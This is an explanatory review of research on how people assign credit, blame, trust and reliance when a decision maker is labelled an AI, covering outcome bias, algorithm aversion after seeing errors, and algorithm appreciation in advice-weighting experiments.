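# How Knowing an Agent Is an AI Changes Credit and Blame for Outcomes

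## What it means for an AI label to change the judgement of an outcome

People judge a decision partly by how it turned out and partly by who made it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make diagnoses, forecasts and other decisions that only people used to make, and psychologists have been testing whether people give the same credit or blame for the same result when an AI system produced it.

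Take a patient who comes to hospital with a stroke. The scan shows bleeding in the brain, but the radiologist, the doctor who reads such scans, misses it, and the patient receives the wrong treatment and dies. Now put an AI system in the radiologist's place and leave everything else alone. The error is identical, yet the family, a jury or the hospital's managers may not react to it in the same way. They may be angrier about the AI's mistake. They may be less angry, because there seems to be nobody to be angry with. Or they may forgive the doctor one error and switch the AI off. What differs between the two stories is the AI label: the information that an adviser or decision maker is an AI, whether or not that information is true. (In experiments it often is not, since researchers can attach the label to advice that people produced.)

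### The four cells of a matched comparison

Measuring the effect of the label requires a matched comparison, in which the action and the outcome are identical and only the AI or human label differs. Many studies of AI and blame have a different design. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes research in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers warned that a radiologist may face greater liability for a miss when an AI had found the abnormality than when no AI was involved. This finding is about a person who works beside an AI, since the radiologist makes the error in every version. In the experiments in *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), a human expert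 erred and an AI assistant caught the error. The errors lowered all eight ratings of the expert, while trust in the AI changed comparatively little. Because the expert made the errors, the experiments don't show whether people would have forgiven the AI for making them.

Even a properly matched pair, the doctor's fatal miss against the AI's, leaves something open. If people rate the AI lower, they may dislike AI diagnosis whatever happens, or they may hold failures against an AI in particular. Separating the two takes good outcomes as well as bad ones, and therefore four cells: AI with a good outcome, AI with a bad outcome, human with a good outcome, human with a bad outcome. The outcome-dependent asymmetry is then a difference of differences between the average ratings in the cells:

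asymmetry = (AI good − AI bad) − (human good − human bad)

The first bracket is how much the outcome changes people's judgement of the AI, and the second is how much it changes their judgement of the human. If the two are equal, the asymmetry is zero. Rearranging the terms gives (AI good − human good) − (AI bad − human bad), which is the effect of the AI label after a success minus its effect after a failure.

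Suppose participants rate the quality of a diagnosis from 0 to 100, and they give a doctor 80 when the patient recovers and 50 when the patient dies. The table compares these ratings with two hypothetical sets of ratings for an AI.

| Invented ratings | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Gap | Average | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 80 | 50 | 30 | 65 | – |
| AI, generally disliked | 70 | 40 | 30 | 55 | 0 |
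| AI, judged more by results | 85 | 45 | 40 | 65 | 10 |

The generally disliked AI is rated 10 points below the doctor whether the patient lives or dies. The AI that people judge more by results has the same average rating as the doctor, so people don't dislike it in general, but success raises its rating more and failure lowers it more. A researcher who tested only the fatal cases would find the first AI rated 10 points below the doctor and the second 5 points below, and might well report the same aversion to AI in both cases.

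When the scale measures blame, bad outcomes usually raise the score, so the bracketed terms are usually negative. A positive asymmetry then means that a bad outcome adds less blame for the AI than for the human.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared how 513 participants in the United States blamed a human, a company and a robot for the same act. In the story, an agent called Jarvis spreads a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the side effect or does not. Many people fall ill if the season is dry, and nobody does if it is rainy. The outcome had no significant overall effect on blame, largely because its effects for the human and the robot ran in opposite directions. The human tended to receive more blame when people fell ill than when nobody did, while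 the robot received less. The interaction between agent and outcome was statistically clear (p < .001) but small, at about 4% of the variance that the other factors left unexplained. The evidence for the robot's reversal alone is weaker, since the difference was significant when the robot knew of the pollution (p = .047) but only a trend when it did not (p = .078). The experiment also did not test credit, because the better outcome was only a lucky escape from harm.

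A four-cell comparison can vary the agent's conduct instead of the outcome. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave participants stories about humans and machines that broke or followed a norm in driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed norm-breakers more, by a similar margin for humans and machines. The difference of differences was therefore near zero, but it measured the effect of conduct. This does not conflict with Stuart and Kneer's result, because their study kept the conduct the same and varied the weather.

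### Trust, reliance, causal responsibility, blame and credit

The ratings in the four cells can measure different things, and much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from treating these as the same thing.

Trust is a person's stated or inferred confidence that an adviser will be right. Reliance is whether the person follows, adjusts or ignores the advice. The two often don't move together. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people sort images with the help of mock AI advice that became much less accurate partway through. They repeatedly asked participants how much they trusted the advice and separately recorded whether they followed it. Stated trust rose after the less accurate stretch, although the researchers had expected it to fall. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, warns that unchanged confidence among clinicians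 does not show unchanged trust, because reliance may vary independently. Surveys of how much people trust an AI are therefore weak evidence of how they will use its next recommendation.

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers usually measure reliance by having people decide once alone and again after seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four informative cases. A person whose first answer was right can keep it despite wrong advice or switch, and a person whose first answer was wrong can accept correct advice or reject it. When the first answer and the advice agree, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the advice, since the person would have given that answer anyway.

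For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, weight on advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose you guess from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds. You are then advised that he weighs 163 pounds, and you revise your guess to 152. You moved 9 of the 20 pounds between your first guess and the advice, so your weight on advice is 9/20, or 0.45. If you had revised your guess to 149, it would have been 0.30. A value of 0 means you ignored the advice, and 1 means you adopted it. People occasionally overshoot the advice or move away from it, and researchers commonly set those values to 1 and 0, respectively. If your first guess had matched the advice, the measure would be undefined because the denominator would be zero.

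In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people did this task. They all saw the same advice, 163 pounds, and on average gave it a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. This difference doesn't show whether 0.45 is too much. Someone who hears from one randomly chosen person should generally average the two estimates, a weight of 0.50, but people tend to move only 30 to 35% of the way toward the other person's estimate. In this task the man weighed 164 pounds, so relying more on the advice made estimates more accurate.

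Three terms for patterns of reliance recur in this literature. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight because it is said to come from an algorithm. Algorithm aversion is preferring a human to an algorithm that performs at least as well. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without checking it enough to catch its errors.

Causal responsibility, blame and credit concern what has already happened. Causal responsibility is how far an agent brought about an outcome, apart from any moral judgement. Blame is a moral or social judgement against an agent for a bad outcome, and credit is a judgement in its favour for a good one. If an infusion pump with a stuck valve delivers a fatal overdose, everyone at the inquiry may agree that the pump caused the death, but nobody will blame it. They will ask who built it, who serviced it and who ignored the alarm. An AI diagnosis system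 falls somewhere between the pump and a doctor, so people can rate the same AI high on causal responsibility and low on blame without contradicting themselves.

Even two moral questions about the same action can get different answers. Stuart and Kneer asked how wrong Jarvis's action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. The type of agent affected blame but made no overall difference to wrongness. Credit and blame for the same task can also differ in size. A surgeon earns little credit for getting through a routine operation but would face a good deal of blame for botching it.

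### Outcome bias

People's judgements of decisions are sensitive to luck even without an AI label. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) is the standard demonstration. In one of its cases, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate the thinking behind the decision, not its result, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

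This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. The physician could not have known which patients would be among the 8%, and the participants saw the same odds in both versions. Across seven such pairs of cases, the success version scored 0.70 points higher on average. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether the outcome ought to count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

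Four further experiments ruled out some simple explanations. Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, because the odds in medical cases may be less clear-cut than they look on paper, and still found the bias. Participants even thought better of someone for turning down a gamble when they learned that it would have lost. In case participants took "bad decision" to mean a decision that ended badly, another experiment also asked how competent the physician would be in future and excluded the answers of people who considered the outcome relevant, but the bias remained.

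The last experiment separated good outcomes from good reasoning. In it, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks for both of them, and that each would get $20 whenever the card was red. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards and the other had an unknown mix. In the most relevant version, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching was a poor move after a red card, which suggested that the unknown deck was rich in red, and a sensible move after a black one. Yet changes in the students' willingness to let the classmate choose for them again mostly followed the outcome. When the classmate switched poorly but won both times, 13 students became more willing and 1 became less willing. When the classmate switched sensibly but lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

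The effect has also been found in larger samples. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes the bypass case, with average ratings of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. The published wording appears to pair the success with an 8% risk of death and the failure with a 2% risk. If so, people gave the worse rating to the safer decision. However, *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce a related earlier finding that chance outcomes sway ratings of how ethical a decision was.

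*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative replication for the AI label because it tests whether the decision maker's identity changes outcome bias when no AI is involved. Each of 692 people read one of four versions of the bypass case, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the outcome was either a success or a failure. After a success, the physician and patient scored almost the same, at 1.81 and 1.76. After a failure, the physician scored 0.45 and the patient 0.90. The outcome gap was therefore 1.36 for the physician and 0.86 for the patient, a difference of 0.50 (p = .005). Since changing the human decision maker can enlarge or shrink outcome bias, an AI label may do the same. The size of any asymmetry also depends on which human the AI is compared with, so an AI that looks harshly judged beside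 a patient might look fairly judged beside a physician.

Aiyer and colleagues note that neither their study nor the original had a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. Experiments on AI need the same baseline, because extra credit for an AI's successes and extra punishment for its failures would each produce the same gap between ratings of successes and failures.

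### What vignettes, paid choices and field records can show

Most of the evidence on blame comes from vignettes, short written scenarios that participants read and then judge. As *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* explains, a vignette lets researchers change one aspect of an AI's involvement at a time and spares real patients from experiments with their care. Vignettes are also the easiest way to get a matched comparison, since the same words can describe a doctor's error and an AI's. However, the events in them have no real consequences. Participants in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* rated the responsibility of a human reviewer and an AI for an inappropriate outcome, but they neither operated an AI nor decided a sentence. Vignettes are therefore good evidence of how people judge a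 described case, which is close to what a juror does, but weaker evidence of what a radiologist does at the end of a shift.

In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants chose whether to base their bonus on a statistical model's estimate or a person's, which was either their own or another participant's, depending on the group. Such choices show which option people will back with money, but not how strongly they prefer it. When the alternative is their own estimate, self-confidence is also easily mistaken for distrust of machines. People discount advice from other people too, so someone who rejects an algorithm in favour of their own guess might have rejected a human adviser just as quickly. Isolating the effect of the AI label requires comparing the algorithm's estimate with another person's, or comparing how much weight people give advice when it is labelled as coming from an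 AI or a person. Choices made for an accuracy bonus are also weak evidence about blame, because someone can think an AI blameless and still not want to bet on it.

Field records, such as hospital logs, lawsuits or team results, show how people acted when the stakes were real. Aiyer and colleagues cite evidence that basketball coaches are more likely to revise their strategies after a loss, which suggests that outcome bias also occurs outside questionnaires. But AIs and humans in the field don't handle matched cases. A hospital may send its AI the easy scans and keep the hard ones for its doctors, in which case the AI's failures will look less excusable because the scans were easier, whatever the effect of the label. Records of blame may also include very few good outcomes, for either AIs or humans. Baron and Hershey observe that we rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned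 out well, and patients do not sue over a correct diagnosis.

### When a difference is a distortion

An asymmetry, once measured, is not yet a mistake. The deciding question is whether a well-informed judge would also treat the two agents differently.

Baron and Hershey accepted that outcomes can legitimately count in judging a decision. A bad result is some evidence of a bad decision if the decision maker knew things that the judge does not, and each result in a series of similar decisions helps to reveal the odds. Their example is again a deck of cards, where draws from a deck of unknown composition are informative, unlike draws with replacement from an ordinary deck. A new AI system can resemble the unknown deck. Suppose a hospital knows from thousands of scans that its radiologist misses 11% of brain bleeds. Its new AI misses either 2% or 20%, and the hospital thinks the two equally likely,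 so its best guess for the AI is also 11%. One more miss by the radiologist does not change the hospital's estimate of the radiologist's miss rate. One miss by the AI makes the 20% figure ten times as likely as the 2% figure and raises the AI's expected miss rate to about 18%, whereas one correct reading lowers it only to about 10%. On these invented numbers, the hospital would be reasoning correctly if it reacted strongly to the AI's first failure and weakly to its first success.

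Other reasons for judging an AI differently depend on facts that people may have wrong. In two of the studies that *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* reviews, patients felt that an AI cannot learn from past mistakes as a human can. That is a fair reason to be less forgiving of a system that never changes, but a poor one if developers correct the system after every reported error. Blame may also differ because of its purpose. One explanation that Stuart and Kneer offer for the low blame on their robot is that people blame in order to change behaviour, so after real harm they look for a human whose behaviour they can change. A well-informed judge might do the same and still think the robot's decision was just as bad as the employee's.

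A fair test of distortion must therefore give participants the facts that would justify judging the two agents differently, especially their error rates, and then measure whether a difference remains. If jurors in the stroke case know that the radiologist and the AI miss the same share of bleeds on the same kind of scan, one death adds nothing to what they know about either's skill, so they have no good reason to lower their opinion of the AI's skill more than the doctor's.

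## Losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err

In forecasting experiments, participants can watch an algorithm and a person make a series of forecasts and see how far off each one was. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported the best-known of these experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*, which gave the phenomenon its name. By an algorithm they meant any fixed rule or formula for turning evidence into a forecast, which is much simpler than a current AI system. Such formulas usually forecast better than people do, by an average of 10% in a review they cite of 136 studies of health and behaviour. Yet people often prefer the human forecaster, and Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that seeing the algorithm make mistakes was part of the reason. A driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late will probably think little of it, but might stop using a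 satnav that had chosen the same detour.

### Five experiments with a paid choice

In Study 1, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They read real data on past applicants, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted how well each student had done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model built from the records of hundreds of students also made these predictions from the same data.

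The researchers randomly assigned participants to four conditions. One group made 15 forecasts and learned how far off they were, a second saw the model's 15 forecasts and their errors, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They had to make the same choice for all ten, and they earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

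The other studies varied this design. In Study 2, every participant saw both sets of forecasts, and the researchers varied the payment rule. In Studies 3a and 3b, participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers instead of judging students, and the model was much more accurate than people at this task. In Study 4, participants chose between the model and a person who had taken part in Study 1.

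| Study | Participants | Task | Human forecaster | Model's average error | Human's average error | Fall in confidence in model | Fall in confidence in human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students | Participant | 23.1 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 206 | Students | Participant | 22.6 | 29.1 | – | – |
| 3a | 410 | States | Participant | 4.3 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3b | 1,036 | States | Participant | 4.4 | 8.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
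| 4 | 354 | Students | Another person | 23.1 | 26.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The errors are measured in percentiles for students and ranks for states, and come from participants who saw both forecasters' results. Each fall in confidence is the difference, on a five-point scale, between participants who had not seen that forecaster's results and those who had. Study 2 had no group that had not seen the results.

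The model outperformed the human forecasters in every study. In Study 1, betting on it would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Yet in all four studies that could test the effect, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This held for those who had seen both the model and the human perform, who had the best evidence for choosing between them. Of these 741 people across the five studies, 610 had seen the model make the smaller average error.

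Confidence in the model was also lower among people who had seen it err. In Study 1, it averaged about 3.0 in the control group and 2.5 among participants who had seen only the model's results. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was 2.7 in the control group and 2.5 among those who had seen only their own results. Dietvorst and colleagues found no significant effect of seeing those results. The human forecasters had made larger errors than the model, so if people had applied one standard to both, confidence in the human forecasts should have fallen at least as much.

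The effect varied between studies. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only the people who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster, the effect on choices remained significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4 but not in Study 3a (p = .111). They explain in a footnote that they ran Study 3b, a larger copy of Study 3a, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. Study 3b did replicate the effect (p = .002 among those who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster), but the effect was modest. Among participants in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen the model's results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had, so most of this group still chose the model after seeing it err.

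Study 4 is the fairest comparison because the human forecaster was a stranger rather than the participant, and participants lost confidence in that human too (p = .023). Their confidence in the model still fell about twice as much, but the difference was much larger in the studies where participants compared the model with themselves. Some of the apparent harshness towards the model in those studies may be reluctance to lose confidence in oneself. Participants also rated their confidence after choosing which forecaster to bet on, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their choice.

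### Four explanations

The most popular explanation for this loss of confidence is that people expect machines to be perfect. Study 3b's control group expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, when it actually ranked 6.0. They also overestimated themselves, expecting 16.7 when the true figure was 2.2. People who had seen the model's results gave it a lower estimate of 15.2, and people who had seen their own results gave themselves a lower estimate of 8.4. The drop was larger for the model in absolute terms, but it closed 62% of the gap between expectation and truth, compared with 57% for participants' estimates of themselves. By this measure, people learned about equally from both sets of results, and the estimate for the model fell further because it started higher.

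In Study 3b, participants in all four conditions rated the model as more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, and the 63% and 55% above come from these participants. This is evidence against another version of the explanation, proposed by some earlier writers, that people accept that an algorithm will err but hope that a human might get everything right.

High standards can still lead people to reject an algorithm. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a later study in which participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal kept to their own forecasts, even though they believed it would beat them. Dietvorst's interpretation is that people treat their own judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better than human judgement.

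Another possible explanation is the belief that algorithms cannot learn. Participants in Studies 2 to 4 rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes, with averages of 3.7 to 3.9 on a scale where 3 means no difference and 5 means that the human is much better, and they gave similar ratings for improving with practice. They rated the model as better at avoiding obvious mistakes and at weighing information consistently. The belief was accurate for these experiments, which used a fixed formula. But the questions were exploratory, and the ratings don't show that the belief caused participants' choices. Stronger evidence comes from work cited in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, in which demonstrating that an algorithm can learn changed people's reactions to it, so the belief probably contributes.

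Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, proposed that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the last, and supported this with nine studies of 4,820 participants in total. Suppose that dissatisfaction equals the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always off by 9 then causes a dissatisfaction of 3 each time. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 25 the other half causes an average dissatisfaction of 2.5, because each outcome causes either 0 or 5. Someone with these preferences will choose the person, even though the person's average error is 12.5, compared with the algorithm's 9.

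According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, people will accept a greater risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. If so, they should resist algorithms most where outcomes are hard to forecast, because even the best algorithm is regularly off by a moderate amount there. Much of the aversion would then have little to do with the AI label, since people would also avoid a human forecaster who was consistent but rarely near-perfect. This explanation fits Study 3b less well, because participants thought the model had the better chance of a perfect forecast, so a preference for near-perfect forecasts should have drawn them towards it.

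The last explanation is that people generalise an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more broadly than they generalise a person's failure to other people. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports this pattern in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, which examined failures in public services such as the allocation of benefits and law enforcement. Longoni and colleagues attribute it to people's tendency to see members of a group as more alike when they don't belong to it themselves, as is the case for everyone with AI systems. This does not explain why participants lost confidence in the specific model they had watched, but it does mean that a new system can start with a damaged reputation because of an unrelated system's mistake, whereas a newly hired official would mostly escape blame for a predecessor's.

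### When a larger loss of trust is reasonable

The earlier example of a hospital with a new AI system showed that one miss can say more about an unfamiliar system than about a familiar doctor. A general rule makes it possible to say how much more. Suppose you expect an adviser to be right 95% of the time. How far one error should lower that figure depends on how much evidence lies behind it, which statisticians can express as a number of earlier observations:

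new expected accuracy = (old expected accuracy × earlier observations + new correct answers) / (earlier observations + new answers)

If your 95% confidence in an algorithm carries the weight of 20 observations, one error lowers it to 19/21, or about 0.90. If it carries the weight of only 4, the same error lowers it to 3.8/5, or 0.76.

Under the same rule, if people expect an adviser to be right 95% of the time, one error lowers that estimate 19 times as much as one correct answer raises it, however many earlier observations they have. The ratio is the expected accuracy divided by the expected error rate (0.95/0.05). Sensible people therefore lose trust faster than they gain it with any adviser they think highly of, human or not.

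Software also tends to repeat its errors more consistently than people do. A tired radiologist who misses a bleed may catch an identical one the next morning, but a program that misses it will generally miss it again on the same scan, as will every copy in other hospitals. One visible error may therefore indicate many unseen ones. Some transference of lost confidence to other systems is also reasonable if they share an underlying model or training data, but the error gives no reason to trust an unrelated system less.

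People can also misjudge which tasks an AI will fail at. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes laboratory experiments in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. They therefore inferred too much from an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy and from its successes on tasks humans find difficult. Being unable to count the letters in a word is a good reason to doubt a colleague's ability to review a contract, but a much weaker reason to doubt a chatbot's.

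These arguments can justify a larger fall in confidence, but they do not justify most of the paid choices. A choice between two forecasters depends on which is better, even if the better one has done much worse than expected. Someone who lowers their estimate of the model's accuracy from 95% to 76% should still prefer it to a person who is right 70% of the time. Participants who had seen both forecasters had 10 or 15 direct comparisons, and 82% of them had seen the model outperform the human. On average they reported about equal confidence in the two, yet most people with equal confidence bet on the human. The possibility of repeated errors doesn't justify these bets either, because the feedback already included whatever errors the model tended to repeat.

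The people who saw only the model's results are harder to fault. They learned that its forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average and had to guess whether they could do better. Their choice cost them money, but it was reasonable given what they had seen. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish strict algorithm aversion from softer forms, such as preferring people when there is no clear evidence about who performs better. The groups that saw both forecasters provide evidence of the strict kind, though the minority who happened to beat the model in the practice round had some reason to choose their own forecasts.

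### Recent studies of AI errors

Dietvorst and colleagues tested simple formulas when most people had little experience of AI advice. Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that errors lower trust in AI systems. They provide much weaker evidence that errors lower trust in an AI more than in a person, mainly because few of them include a person for comparison.

Han and Ko (2025) ran two experiments on trust in financial advice, reported in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*. In the first, 189 South Korean investors read identical fund recommendations from either a human expert or an AI adviser, and rated their trust in the AI higher (4.79 against 4.44 on a seven-point scale). In the second, 294 investors went through three rounds of advice. Some received a recommendation in the second round that lost money, and their trust in that round was nearly a full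 point lower than that of investors whose advice had stayed accurate.

Han and Ko's own comparison does not support their description of trust in AI as unusually sensitive to errors. The AI kept its advantage throughout, and the type of adviser did not significantly change how trust moved from round to round, though this null result can't rule out a small difference. The loss of trust was also short-lived. By the third round, trust had risen from an initial 4.50 to 4.75 among investors who received an explanation of the error, from 4.55 to 4.73 among those who received no explanation, and from 4.60 to 4.88 among those who never saw an error. Because trust rose in all three groups, the explanation can account for only part of the recovery. All of these figures come from hypothetical investments, with no money at stake.

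In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), fifty licensed pharmacists used an image-recognition system to help check whether the pills in a bottle matched the prescription. After each case, they learned whether the AI had been right, then rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. The system is normally 98.5% accurate, but the researchers chose enough difficult images to lower its accuracy to about 79%. Trust changed by an average of 15.8 points after an error and 3.0 points after a correct output.

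Kim and colleagues call this a negativity bias, but the updating rule predicts most of the imbalance. Someone who expects 79% accuracy should move 3.8 times as far after an error as after a correct answer. The pharmacists moved 5.3 times as far, which would be right for someone who expected 84%. The size of the shifts is harder to justify. After 50 cases, one more error should lower an estimate of the system's accuracy by about 1.5 points. The pharmacists' reactions shrank with experience, but only by about 0.4 of a point with each further error. Perhaps their ratings partly expressed annoyance at the latest output. The experiment had no human assistant who made the same errors, so it cannot show whether any such annoyance was specific to AI.

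Neither of these studies measured reliance. In studies that did, people often followed an AI they had seen fail. In Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 68 nurses and physicians each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong, and learned after each one whether it had been correct. They trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). Their trust declined only slightly over the session, although the AI was wrong more than half the time. Participants in Peters and Scharlau's image-sorting task accepted 45% of the wrong advice and 86% of the correct advice. Telling them to remain sceptical made almost no difference to how much wrong advice they accepted (44%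 with the instruction, 46% without). Neither experiment compared the AI with a human adviser.

The most informative recent study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), measured reliance and included a human comparison. Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and used the fifth to measure the effect of this record.

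When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently helpful model 67% of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Their reliance began high and fell only as they saw evidence of errors. Without this feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. So people lose confidence in a failing AI if something outside the conversation shows them its errors.

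In the last experiment, some participants talked to other people instead of a language model. Participants followed the language model more often than the human advisers (83% versus 65%), even though everyone received feedback. A good record also helped the language model more than it helped the human advisers. This need not contradict Dietvorst and colleagues. The experiment compared advisers who had been right every time with advisers who had been right half the time, so the AI's larger gain from a perfect record is also a larger loss from a mixed one. The AI could therefore be followed more often overall and still lose more by erring. However, the language model and the human advisers wrote their own arguments, so the differences may come from how well each of them argued rather than from the AI label.

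Two other results suggest that people do not always penalize AI. Participants in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* were slower to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person but agreed with both equally often. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a human adviser made the errors, and the resulting loss of trust did not differ significantly by whether or how an AI assistant intervened.

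### Letting people adjust the algorithm

If people give up on algorithms because they cannot correct the errors, some control over the output should help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (circulated in 2016, published in 2018). In the first experiment, 288 people forecast school pupils' percentiles on a mathematics test and could choose to use a statistical model. They were told before choosing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. In a second experiment, with the airline task and 1,040 people, the share choosing the model rose from 47% to between 75% and 77% when participants could adjust its forecasts.

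The size of the adjustment people could make hardly affected whether they chose the model. In a third experiment, 71% chose it when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2, compared with 47% when they could not adjust them at all. People seem to have wanted some part in the forecast more than the power to fix serious errors, since a change of 2 percentiles barely corrects a forecast that is off by 17. Even those with a limit of 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 5 on average.

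In a fourth experiment, 818 people learned how far off their forecasts had been. Satisfaction with the process and confidence in it then fell among those who had been unable to change the model's forecasts, but not among those who had been able to, even though the second group's results were slightly worse. When everyone chose a method for a second round, 30% of the people who had made adjustments chose to use only the model's forecasts, compared with 12% of those who had not been allowed to make any.

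Forecasts stayed accurate when adjustments were limited. In the second round, people who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who used the model alone (18.2). The average error was 20.3 for people who could adjust freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People picked their own method, so part of these differences may come from differences between the people who chose each one. Letting people replace whole forecasts was less reliable. In the airline task, this option attracted as many users as small adjustments did, but their overall accuracy was no better than that of the group that could change nothing.

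It is less clear how far this applies to current AI systems. The experiments offered people a number to accept, adjust slightly or refuse, but someone who asks a language model for a draft can rewrite all of it or ask for another. *The guarded engagement loop* suggests that people who see a language model err may change how they use it instead of giving it up. Control over the final decision does not prevent a loss of trust, since Kim and colleagues' pharmacists made that decision for every bottle and their trust still dropped sharply after each error. None of these recent studies tested whether control makes people more willing to keep using such a system, which would require an experiment that lets only some users change the AI's output.

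## Giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm

People who have not seen an algorithm make a mistake often prefer it to a human. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, the groups that had seen no results either favoured the statistical model or split about evenly between it and the human forecaster. Logg and colleagues also studied people who received advice without knowing the adviser's past accuracy.

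### The same advice under two labels

In most of Logg and colleagues' six experiments, participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. In the first three, the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the same number to an algorithm or to people. The table gives the average weight on advice under each label, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The last row comes from another experiment, reported in their discussion.

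| Task | Participants | Human source | Weight, algorithm label | Weight, human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast the chart positions of ten songs | 215 | Average of 275 participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how much a stranger would like a possible date | 286 | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the man's weight again | 154 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
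| Another visual estimate | 671 | One person chosen at random from 314 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Labelling advice as an algorithm's increased the weight participants gave it by between 0.10 and 0.16 every time, even for romantic attraction, where a computer's advice might seem unreliable. Logg and colleagues recruited 119 researchers, largely through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgement, showed them the materials of the dating experiment and offered a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted the opposite result, expecting participants to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

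In the fourth experiment, a third of the participants could choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person. Of these 52 people, 39 chose the algorithm, so their appreciation of algorithmic advice did not depend on hiding the human alternative.

Some of this preference is a sensible guess about quality, since an algorithm probably draws on more information than a single unknown participant. That reasoning is weaker in the song and dating experiments, where the human label referred to 275 or 48 people, because the average of a crowd is usually a good estimate. Those two experiments are therefore better evidence that people give advice more weight because it is labeled as coming from an algorithm.

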